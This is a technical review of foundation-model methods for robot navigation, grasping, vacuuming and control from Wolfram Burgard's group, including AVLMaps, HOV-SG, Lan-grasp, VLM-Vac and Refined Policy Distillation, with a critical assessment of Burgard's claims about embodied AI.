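If a room has four tables, "go to the table" is ambiguous however good the map is. People resolve this by adding a detail, such as "the table where you heard coughing". In *Audio Visual Language Maps for Robot Navigation*, Huang, Mees and colleagues (2023) extended the map to use such details and called the result AVLMaps. The system splits the audio from the mapping drive into clips wherever there is silence. It computes an embedding for each clip with AudioCLIP, a version of CLIP also trained on sound, and stores it at the robot's position when the clip was recorded. Other parts of the system find the place where a photograph was taken, or a type of room.

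Each part returns a heatmap, a grid of values between 0 and 1 that fall with distance from the match. The system multiplies the heatmaps point by point and drives to the maximum:

H = H₁ ∘ H₂ ∘ …

If the robot is told to go to "the sofa near the sound of glass breaking", the sofa is the main target, so its heat falls by 0.1 every 5 centimetres and reaches zero half a metre away. The sound is only a hint, so its heat falls ten times more slowly. If the sound clip matches perfectly, a sofa one metre from where the robot heard it scores 1 × 0.8 and a sofa four metres away scores 1 × 0.2, so the robot goes to the first.

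Multiplying evidence in this way resembles the Bayes filter and also assumes that the cues are independent, given the target. But the team chose the decay rates that produce the values by hand, and every cell labelled "sofa" starts at 1, even if the label is doubtful. The product therefore ranks places but does not give the probability that the robot is right.

The ranking still helps a great deal. When the same sound occurred in several places, the system located the right one to within half a metre in 26 per cent of 119 tests using AudioCLIP alone, and in 54 per cent when it also knew a nearby object. A photograph taken near the target raised the success rate for ambiguous objects from 8 to 62 per cent. The robot reached both goals in 29 per cent of complete navigation runs with one ambiguous sound and one ambiguous object.

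Queries that specified a kind of room were harder, and VLMaps placed the object within a metre of the right spot in only 8 per cent of cases. The cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier knowledge when it is trained further. CLIP was trained on captions of whole pictures, so it can recognize a kitchen. LSeg's further training on outlined objects made it better at recognizing chairs but erased much of that broader knowledge. AVLMaps therefore keeps a second, sparse map of ordinary CLIP embeddings, one for each camera frame, which raised the rate to 24 per cent. Even with perfect knowledge of the rooms, the rate was only 44 per cent, so finding the object inside the right room remained a problem.

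### Newer models in the same map

Because each part of the system is separate, an engineer can replace one pretrained model with a better one. Huang, Mees and colleagues (2024) tried this in a longer journal article, *Multimodal Spatial Language Maps for Robot Navigation and Manipulation*, and concluded that performance "scales with the capabilities of the underlying foundation models". The robot had to reach the source of a sound, the location of a photograph and two objects.

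| Audio model | Vision model | Sound goals, per cent | Object goals, per cent | All four in a row, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioCLIP | LSeg | 71.0 | 41.8 | 17.0 |
| CLAP | LSeg | 81.0 | 52.0 | 19.0 |
| CLAP | SAM + CLIP | 80.0 | 40.5 | 12.0 |
| CLAP | OVSeg | 81.0 | 53.5 | 21.0 |

The audio result fits the claim, but the vision results do not. CLAP was trained on more, and more varied, recordings than AudioCLIP, and the share of sounds it found was ten points higher. OVSeg scored 1.5 points higher than LSeg, and SAM (Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects without naming them) combined with CLIP scored 11.5 points lower. Huang and colleagues explain that SAM's outlines depend heavily on settings that need tuning for each scene, and that CLIP performs poorly on cut-out regions.

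The object-goal score also rose unexpectedly between the first two rows, from 41.8 to 52.0 per cent, although only the audio model changed. Perhaps the robot started towards the objects from better positions after finding more of the sounds. Since something other than the vision model can shift this score by ten points, the loss with SAM and CLIP is hard to interpret too. Two audio models and three vision models are also too few to establish a trend. The table supports a weaker claim, that a better model can improve the part of the system it belongs to if its output suits the map.

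The real-world results were similar to those of VLMaps. A mobile robot reached 10 of 20 goals specified by sounds, images and objects, and 6 of 10 that combined several cues with a spatial relation. The team mixed the sounds into the recording afterwards because the robot's vibration drowned out a loudspeaker in the room. The "manipulation" in the title refers to a test in which a robot arm had to move its gripper to within 10 centimetres of a target on a table, but did not have to pick anything up. It reached all 20 image goals, all 12 sound goals, 9 of 13 objects and 9 of 10 ambiguous targets.

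AVLMaps records where the robot was when it heard a sound, which may be some distance from the source, and the sound has usually stopped by the time someone gives the command. People who walk past during mapping leave trails of false points. The most serious limitation is that the map doesn't change after the mapping drive, so if someone has since moved a chair, the robot goes to the chair's old position.

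### Floors, rooms and objects

A grid of embeddings also grows quickly with the size of the building, and it does not represent separate floors. Werby, Huang and colleagues, including Abhinav Valada and Burgard, replaced the grid with a scene graph in *Hierarchical Open-Vocabulary 3D Scene Graphs for Language-Grounded Robot Navigation* (2024). Their system, HOV-SG, uses a tree in which a building contains floors, floors contain rooms and rooms contain objects.

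HOV-SG uses SAM to outline objects in each frame and merges outlines that overlap in space. It assigns each outlined region a weighted sum of the CLIP embeddings of the whole image, the object with its background, and the object cut out. For each merged object, it groups all the embeddings collected for the object's points and keeps one from the largest group, so a few bad views affect the result less than they would in an average. It finds floors from the heights where points are concentrated and rooms from the walls on the floor plan. It assigns each room ten CLIP embeddings that represent typical views from inside it.

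A language model splits "find the toilet in the bathroom on floor 2" into a floor, a room and an object. The system finds the best match for the floor, then for the room on that floor, then for the object in that room, and plans a path to it that can include stairs.

This recovers the rooms that LSeg had lost. HOV-SG named 74 per cent of rooms exactly as people did, compared with 59 per cent when GPT-4 guessed each room from the objects that HOV-SG had recognized in it. Across eight scanned homes, HOV-SG's graphs took up 1.5 gigabytes, compared with 6.1 for VLMaps, although HOV-SG's embeddings are twice as long. Object recognition is still weak. With 1,624 possible names, HOV-SG's top five guesses included the right one for only 18 per cent of objects. Werby and colleagues give the VLMaps figure as 0.05 per cent in their table and 5 per cent in the text. The lower figure would be worse than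 random guessing, which gives 0.3 per cent, so the comparison with VLMaps may be unreliable.

The team then tested a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot in a two-storey office building. The graph contained the right object for 29 of 41 requests, and the robot reached 23 of them. It failed to find four of nine rooms, mostly because meeting rooms, seminar rooms and dining rooms look alike. In one failed run, the robot stopped close enough to a whiteboard but on the wrong side of the wall it hung on. Straight-line distance was a poor test of arrival in that run, and most of the experiments above use the same test to measure success.

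Researchers still use HOV-SG for comparison. *FRAME* (2026), a paper on robots' memory of scenes, tests a version of HOV-SG without floors or navigation. But HOV-SG builds its graph too slowly to run while the robot is driving, and it too assumes that nothing moves.

### When the furniture moves

*BYE* (Huang, Yan and Burgard, 2024) addresses one part of that problem, which is recognising objects after they have been moved. If someone rearranges a flat that a robot has mapped, the robot has to work out which chair is which when it returns so that it can update its map.

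CLIP can tell a chair from a lamp but often cannot tell two office chairs apart. BYE therefore trains a small network from scratch, using only the first tour of the flat. The network receives the coloured 3D points of an object from a single view. It learns with a contrastive loss, as CLIP does, but each true pair is two views of the same object. On the second tour, the system finds the ten stored views most similar to each new view and counts them as votes. It adds these votes to CLIP's similarity scores and chooses the best overall one-to-one matching.

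In ten simulated rooms with 252 movable objects, CLIP alone matched 88.9 per cent correctly, the small network alone 85.7 per cent and the two together 95.6 per cent. With eight similar real chairs in three rooms, CLIP scored 62.5 per cent in three of the four rearrangements, and the combination made no mistakes. CLIP's general knowledge from pretraining and the small network's limited local experience corrected each other's errors. The task is easier than returning to a real home, though, because BYE receives the outlines of the objects and the camera's positions from other software or the simulator, and nobody adds or removes anything between the tours.

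### Navigation without a stored map

Some researchers prefer robots that navigate without a map. Naver Labs Europe's *Foundation Models for Robot Navigation* describes robots that need no earlier scan of a building. A single network turns camera images into speed commands. It is trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator that copies the real robot's acceleration and braking. The robot drives through real offices at 0.7 metres per second without stopping to plan. A moved chair causes it no special difficulty because it reacts to what is in front of it.

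In one of the laboratory's demonstrations, a conventional robot with a 2D map hits a high chair that the trained robot avoids. This is weak evidence against maps in general, because the conventional robot's laser measured distance at a single height and missed the upper part of the chair. VLMaps uses a depth camera to map obstacles over a range of heights, and would probably have included that part if the chair had been there during mapping.

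The trained robots also appear to build something like a map themselves. In a study of 262 real runs, Naver Labs Europe found that the network's memory "holds elements of emerging maps". The disagreement is therefore partly about whether engineers should design the map or let the robot learn it in training. With a designed map, a robot can follow a request to go to the spot between the sofa and the TV, drones and wheeled robots can use the same map, and an engineer can see which label was wrong. The Naver robots head for coordinates or for the place in a photograph, which requires much less understanding of language, and nobody can correct a wrong entry in their memory by hand.

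*Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of drones that follow instructions, reports a general move from separate modules to single large models. It still lists VLMaps among the methods for long tasks, where a drone has to keep track of places its camera no longer shows.

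## Foundation models on robots at Nuremberg, 2023–2026, and Burgard's stated view

VLMaps and its successors use pretrained models to work out where things are. At Nuremberg, Burgard's group has also used such models to decide what a robot should do when it gets there. Mirjalili's dissertation, *Leveraging Foundation Models for Enhancing Robot Perception and Action* (2025), presents four systems, including one for grasping and one for vacuuming. Burgard supervised the dissertation, which was the first defended at the University of Technology Nuremberg. According to Mirjalili, Burgard proposed the basic ideas for the grasping and vacuuming systems, and she designed both and ran the experiments. He is the last author of the paper on each system.

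### Grasping an object by the right part

*Lan-grasp* (Mirjalili, Krawez and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to choose which part of an object a robot should hold. A conventional grasp planner searches for a physically stable grip, so it may grip an ice cream by the scoop instead of the cone. *Lan-grasp* prompts GPT-4 with the object's name, and the model outputs the part to hold, such as "cone". OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary object detector, then draws a box around the cone in the camera image, and the program projects the box onto a 3D scan of the object.

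GraspIt!, a standard planner that divides a scene into an object to grasp and obstacles to avoid, then finds the grip. Lan-grasp labels the scan inside the box as the object and everything else as an obstacle, so GraspIt! searches for stable grips on the cone that avoid touching the ice cream. The team did not train or fine-tune any of the models.

To test the choice of part, the team showed 83 people photographs with two parts marked on each object and asked where they would hold it. The score for each object is

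similarity = 1 − |p_people − p_method|

where p is the share of grasps on a given part. Of the people asked, 77 per cent would hold a mug by its handle. Lan-grasp always does, so it scores 0.77 on the mug. Averaged over 15 objects it scored 0.94, compared with 0.67 for GraspGPT, an earlier system that also uses a language model, and 0.31 for GraspIt! alone. Lan-grasp agreed with the majority on every object, so no method that always picks the same part could have scored higher. A robot carried out grasps on 11 objects, but the score covers only the choice of part and not whether the grip held.

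The usual part is sometimes the wrong one, for instance when a lit candle stands next to it. For such cases the team added a loop in which GPT-4o inspects the image, rejects parts that are hidden, broken or risky, and suggests another. In 18 difficult scenes, GPT-4o found the right part 91 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Removing the prompt's instruction to begin by analysing the image lowered GPT-4o's result to 65 per cent, almost as large a drop as switching to the smaller model.

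In a later version of the paper, the robot also puts objects down. Mirjalili and colleagues found that general vision-language models could recognize when a bottle was upright but had difficulty determining how to turn a tilted one. They therefore used a model called SAM 3D to reconstruct the object in the gripper in 3D from a single image. The program renders the reconstruction in six orientations, a vision-language model picks the upright one, and the program calculates the required rotation geometrically. Objects stayed standing in 26 of 30 trials. Three of the four failures involved a transparent wine glass.

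### A vacuum robot that learns from GPT-4o

A vacuum robot has to distinguish crumbs from a ring or a sock. GPT-4o can do this without task-specific training, but querying it about every camera image is slow and expensive. *VLM-Vac* (Mirjalili, Krawez and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses knowledge distillation, training YOLOv8n, a small object detector, on GPT-4o's outputs.

The small model labels each object "suck" or "avoid". If its confidence is below 0.9, the system sends the image to GPT-4o, which names the object, the quantity, the action and the type of floor. OWL-ViT adds a box around the object, and the system stores the example. At the end of each day, the small model trains on stored examples and should need GPT-4o less often the next day.

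If it trained only on the latest day's images, it would forget the other rooms. Training on all the images collected so far avoids this but takes longer every day. VLM-Vac turns GPT-4o's descriptions into text embeddings, groups similar ones and draws the same number of examples from each group. The team chose text because grouping by image features mostly sorted the images by floor and put rings, crumbs and pet waste together. On average, 93 per cent of the images in a text-based group belonged together, compared with 74 per cent in a group based on image features.

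The team used a TurtleBot, a research robot derived from the Roomba, to photograph 12 kinds of object on three floors. They divided the images into nine virtual days, so that the robot in effect visited each room every third day. The F1 score below runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier raises few false alarms and misses little. The results are averages from day four onwards.

| Daily training | F1 score | Energy for training, kilojoules |
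|---|---|---|
| Latest day's images only | 0.239 | 26.1 |
| Balanced selection (VLM-Vac) | 0.913 | 39.3 |
| All images so far | 0.930 | 83.6 |

VLM-Vac saved 53 per cent of the energy and lost less than two points of accuracy. The energy figure covers training on the team's own graphics cards and excludes GPT-4o's energy use. The small model ran on a workstation because the TurtleBot has no graphics processor. Mirjalili and colleagues expect it to run fast enough on a chip that fits in a robot, but did not test this.

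The system queries GPT-4o only when the small model's confidence is low, so mistakes made with high confidence go uncorrected. The team suggests adding a detector for unfamiliar inputs, which would address the problem with unknown objects that Burgard and his coauthors described in 2018.

### Turning a general model into an expert

Lan-grasp and VLM-Vac use models that have never controlled a robot. Vision-language-action models output movements directly, but they often fail when the setup changes. In *Refined Policy Distillation*, Jülg, Burgard and Walter (2025) tested two of them, Octo (93 million parameters) and OpenVLA (7 billion), on eight tasks in the simulator ManiSkill2, whose images look unlike the real recordings the models had learned from. Both failed every attempt. The team then fine-tuned both on simulated demonstrations of six of the tasks.

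| Success after fine-tuning, per cent | Octo | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Pull a cube | 90 | 92 |
| Push a cube | 67 | 27 |
| Roll a ball | 10 | 4 |
| Pick up a cube | 9 | 6 |
| Stand a peg upright | 0 | 12 |
| Stack two cubes | 1 | 3 |

Refined Policy Distillation (RPD) trains a much smaller student network for one task at a time, with the general model as its teacher. The student learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Training maximizes

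L = L_reward − (μ(s) − a_teacher)²

averaged over many steps. The first term comes from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and grows as the student earns more reward. The second is a penalty for the distance between μ(s), the student's average action in situation s, and the teacher's action there. Early in training, the teacher steers the student towards the cube when random movements would rarely reach it. The reward then lets the student improve on the teacher. The form of the penalty matters, because a variant that also pushed the student to vary its actions less and less copied the teacher too closely and barely surpassed it.

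On picking up a cube, students reached about 80 per cent, compared with 9 and 6 per cent for their teachers. PPO without a teacher reached about the same level as the students, but learned more slowly and less steadily. When the simulator gave a reward only at the end of an attempt, PPO alone learned nothing on most of the six tasks, while RPD succeeded.

The team also moved the camera slightly in the cube-pushing task. Octo's success rate fell from 67 per cent to zero, and OpenVLA's from 27 per cent to 4.5. Students trained from the new viewpoint still learned the task and did better than PPO alone, so a teacher that never finishes a task can evidently still guide a student usefully. This does not make the student robust to camera changes, though, because it trained with the camera in its new position.

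RPD raises the low success rate but gives up generality, since each student learns only one task. It also depends on a teacher with some relevant experience. In two tasks that required a tool, Octo and OpenVLA moved the cube directly instead of using the tool. When the reward depended on using the tool, their guidance hindered the student, and PPO alone did better. All of these experiments were in simulation. The review *The Duality of Generative AI and Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* (2024, since updated) calls the results preliminary and names the transfer to real robots as the main challenge.

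Jülg and colleagues suggest that their experts could produce training data for general models. *Beyond Policy Patches* (2026), by other researchers, introduces a related method that transfers the skills of reinforcement learning specialists into one vision-language-action model, which carries out the whole task without switching to a separate controller.

### Helping a rigid arm keep up

A robot can also carry out a movement badly even when a general model has chosen the right one. Hechtl, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) study this problem on industrial arms in *Enabling Dynamic Tracking in Vision-Language-Action Models*. Burgard is the last author, and the other three work at Siemens. "Tracking" here means how closely the arm follows its commanded path, not how well it follows moving objects.

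Industrial arms are rigid and can break things on contact, so a controller makes them behave as if a spring and a damper connected them to their target:

Λ · ë + D · ė + K · e = F

Here e is the distance between the target and the arm, and the dots mark its rate of change and its acceleration. K is the stiffness of the spring, D the damping, Λ the inertia and F the force from contact. A vision-language-action model usually supplies only a series of target positions, and the controller treats each one as a place to stop, so the damper brakes even intended movements. At a steady speed v, with nothing in the way, the arm trails its target by D · v / K. A stiffer spring reduces the lag but makes contact more dangerous.

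The remedy is to tell the controller how fast the target is moving. The team calculates this from successive positions:

velocity ≈ (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) / Δt

If the targets are one centimetre apart and arrive every twentieth of a second, the arm should move at 20 centimetres per second. The damper then resists only deviations from that speed, and the steady lag disappears without a stiffer spring.

The test task was to pick up a cube and push it through a hole with one millimetre of clearance. π0.5, the general model that also appears in the CALVIN comparisons, averaged 7.35 seconds with positions alone and 6.05 seconds with velocities, 18 per cent less. Some of that improvement may come from better demonstrations, because people steering the arm also worked faster with the new controller. At 60 updates per second, their average time fell from 9.31 to 5.34 seconds. The arm needs the same kind of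 controller in training and in use. A model trained on data recorded with velocities but run without them took 10.01 seconds and succeeded least often.

Hechtl and colleagues also had π0.5 output smooth curves instead of separate points. This took 7.45 seconds, no faster than the original, probably because small jumps between successive curves made the arm jerk. It still succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts, and the team suspects that the jerks helped to wiggle the cube into the hole.

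### Predicting touch

Cameras give little information about contact, and touch sensors give none until contact begins. *FlowTouch* (Bien, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026, with Burgard as last author) predicts the touch reading before contact. The system reconstructs the object in 3D from an RGB-D image and generates the image that a camera-based touch sensor would produce at a chosen spot. In simulation, a classifier using these generated images judged whether a grasp would hold with 81.35 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.83 per cent using the simulator's own touch images. FlowTouch had not been trained on the dataset used in this test. The system struggles with shapes unlike those in its training data, and it needs the reconstruction to be accurate to about a millimetre.

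### Burgard's position

Burgard set out his view of the field at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026. Yang Liang (2026) published a Chinese transcript of the interpreted talk, *The Silent Supermarket*, on the news site DoNews. The transcript contains obvious errors, such as replacing the word for "distillation" with a near-homophone that means "really keep". One can therefore only paraphrase what he said.

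He argued that robots need more than the text and images on the internet that models like ChatGPT learn from. They also need touch and other senses, and a model of how the real world behaves. To open a drawer, he said, a robot must know what a drawer is, where to grip it and what counts as open. To tidy a kitchen, it also needs some idea of what people mean by a tidy kitchen. He illustrated this with his group's work, including semantic grasping, the vacuum robot and a system for predicting touch, which he described as an early model.

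His second concern was learning after deployment. Today's models need retraining to take in anything new. He considered managing a new model every few months already hard, and robots might need updates overnight. He proposed an "internet of robots" that would pool data from robots around the world in one model, so that they could keep learning. He said truly successful robots for homes and workplaces would still take several years and require investment in hardware and data.

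A year earlier, in the abstract of a conference talk, *The Challenges to Realize Embodied AI/Physical AI*, Burgard (2025) named uncertainty as the key challenge, because "no sensors and actuators are perfect". He wanted to combine probabilistic methods with deep learning and then use foundation models to cope better with complex, changing environments. Uncertainty does not come up in the Beijing transcript, and it plays only a small part in the Nuremberg systems. VLM-Vac uses a simple confidence threshold to act on uncertainty, but none of the systems tracks it the way a Bayes filter does.

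In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, Burgard said in an interview with Steinke (2022), *A world of work with mixed robo-human teams*, that public fears of intelligent machines were understandable, since nobody knows exactly how an innovation will affect their life. But he thought films and novels had given robots an unfairly bad image in Europe. He said that a robot should be able to judge whether it is allowed to do something, and called learning rules and social norms "a major challenge". He added that there would always be tasks people would not want to hand over to AI, such as the administration of justice.

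Burgard and Björn Ommer of LMU Munich, a coauthor of FlowTouch, help coordinate the scientific work of the Bavarian AI Foundation Model Initiative. According to the University of Technology Nuremberg, the initiative involves about 50 researchers from eleven universities. They plan to build a multimodal model with an emphasis on open source, starting with health and with robotics and perception.

### How well the evidence supports him

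His group's experiments support the claim that text and images are not enough. A model that recognizes an upright bottle but cannot work out how to turn a tilted one upright lacks geometric knowledge that a robot needs. SAM 3D supplied that knowledge, although it had learned from 3D models and images rather than robots. The team noticed that its reconstructions of more than 30 objects all had one axis pointing in the object's natural "up" direction. SAM 3D's developers had not documented this, which suggests that pretraining can teach a model more about the physical world than its designers intended.

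The strongest evidence that scale is closing the gap comes from CALVIN, where the best large models of 2026 score close to the maximum in an unseen room, far above HULC. Those models combine internet pretraining with robot data, and some were also trained through practice in the simulator, so the improvement cannot be attributed to size alone. Models with good scores can also be fragile, as X-VLA's performance dropped sharply after a camera shift.

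Burgard's internet of robots also assumes that scale will help, with robots supplying the data. Octo and OpenVLA are an early test of that idea because both learned from recordings pooled across many kinds of robot. They still failed in an unfamiliar simulator and lost most or all of their remaining success when the camera moved. A much larger pool might work better, but these two results show that pooling alone does not guarantee robustness.

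The case for touch is plausible but less well tested. FlowTouch predicts whether a grasp will hold, but its developers have not yet shown that it improves a robot's grasping. In the cube task, π0.5 handled a one-millimetre clearance without touch images because the controller yielded to contact forces. Other groups share Burgard's interest in touch. *VT-WAM* (2026) trains a robot model to predict future images, touch readings and actions together. On a real robot, the model skips the future images but still predicts touch.

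VLM-Vac partly addresses the retraining problem by updating daily with less than half the energy of full retraining. However, it updates a small detector with two possible answers, which is much simpler than updating a model that controls an arm. RPD requires new training for every task.

His forecast of several more years is the hardest to check. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 438 articles, lists many of the same obstacles, including scarce data, weak physical grounding and models too slow for real-time use. *Beyond Policy Patches*, from November 2026, adds that researchers still test reinforcement learning for these models largely in simulation, because they cannot run many real attempts in parallel. Counting how often a robot succeeds in homes it has never entered would be a direct test. None of the Nuremberg papers described here does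 this, and VLM-Vac's score of 0.913 covers only the days after the robot had visited every room.
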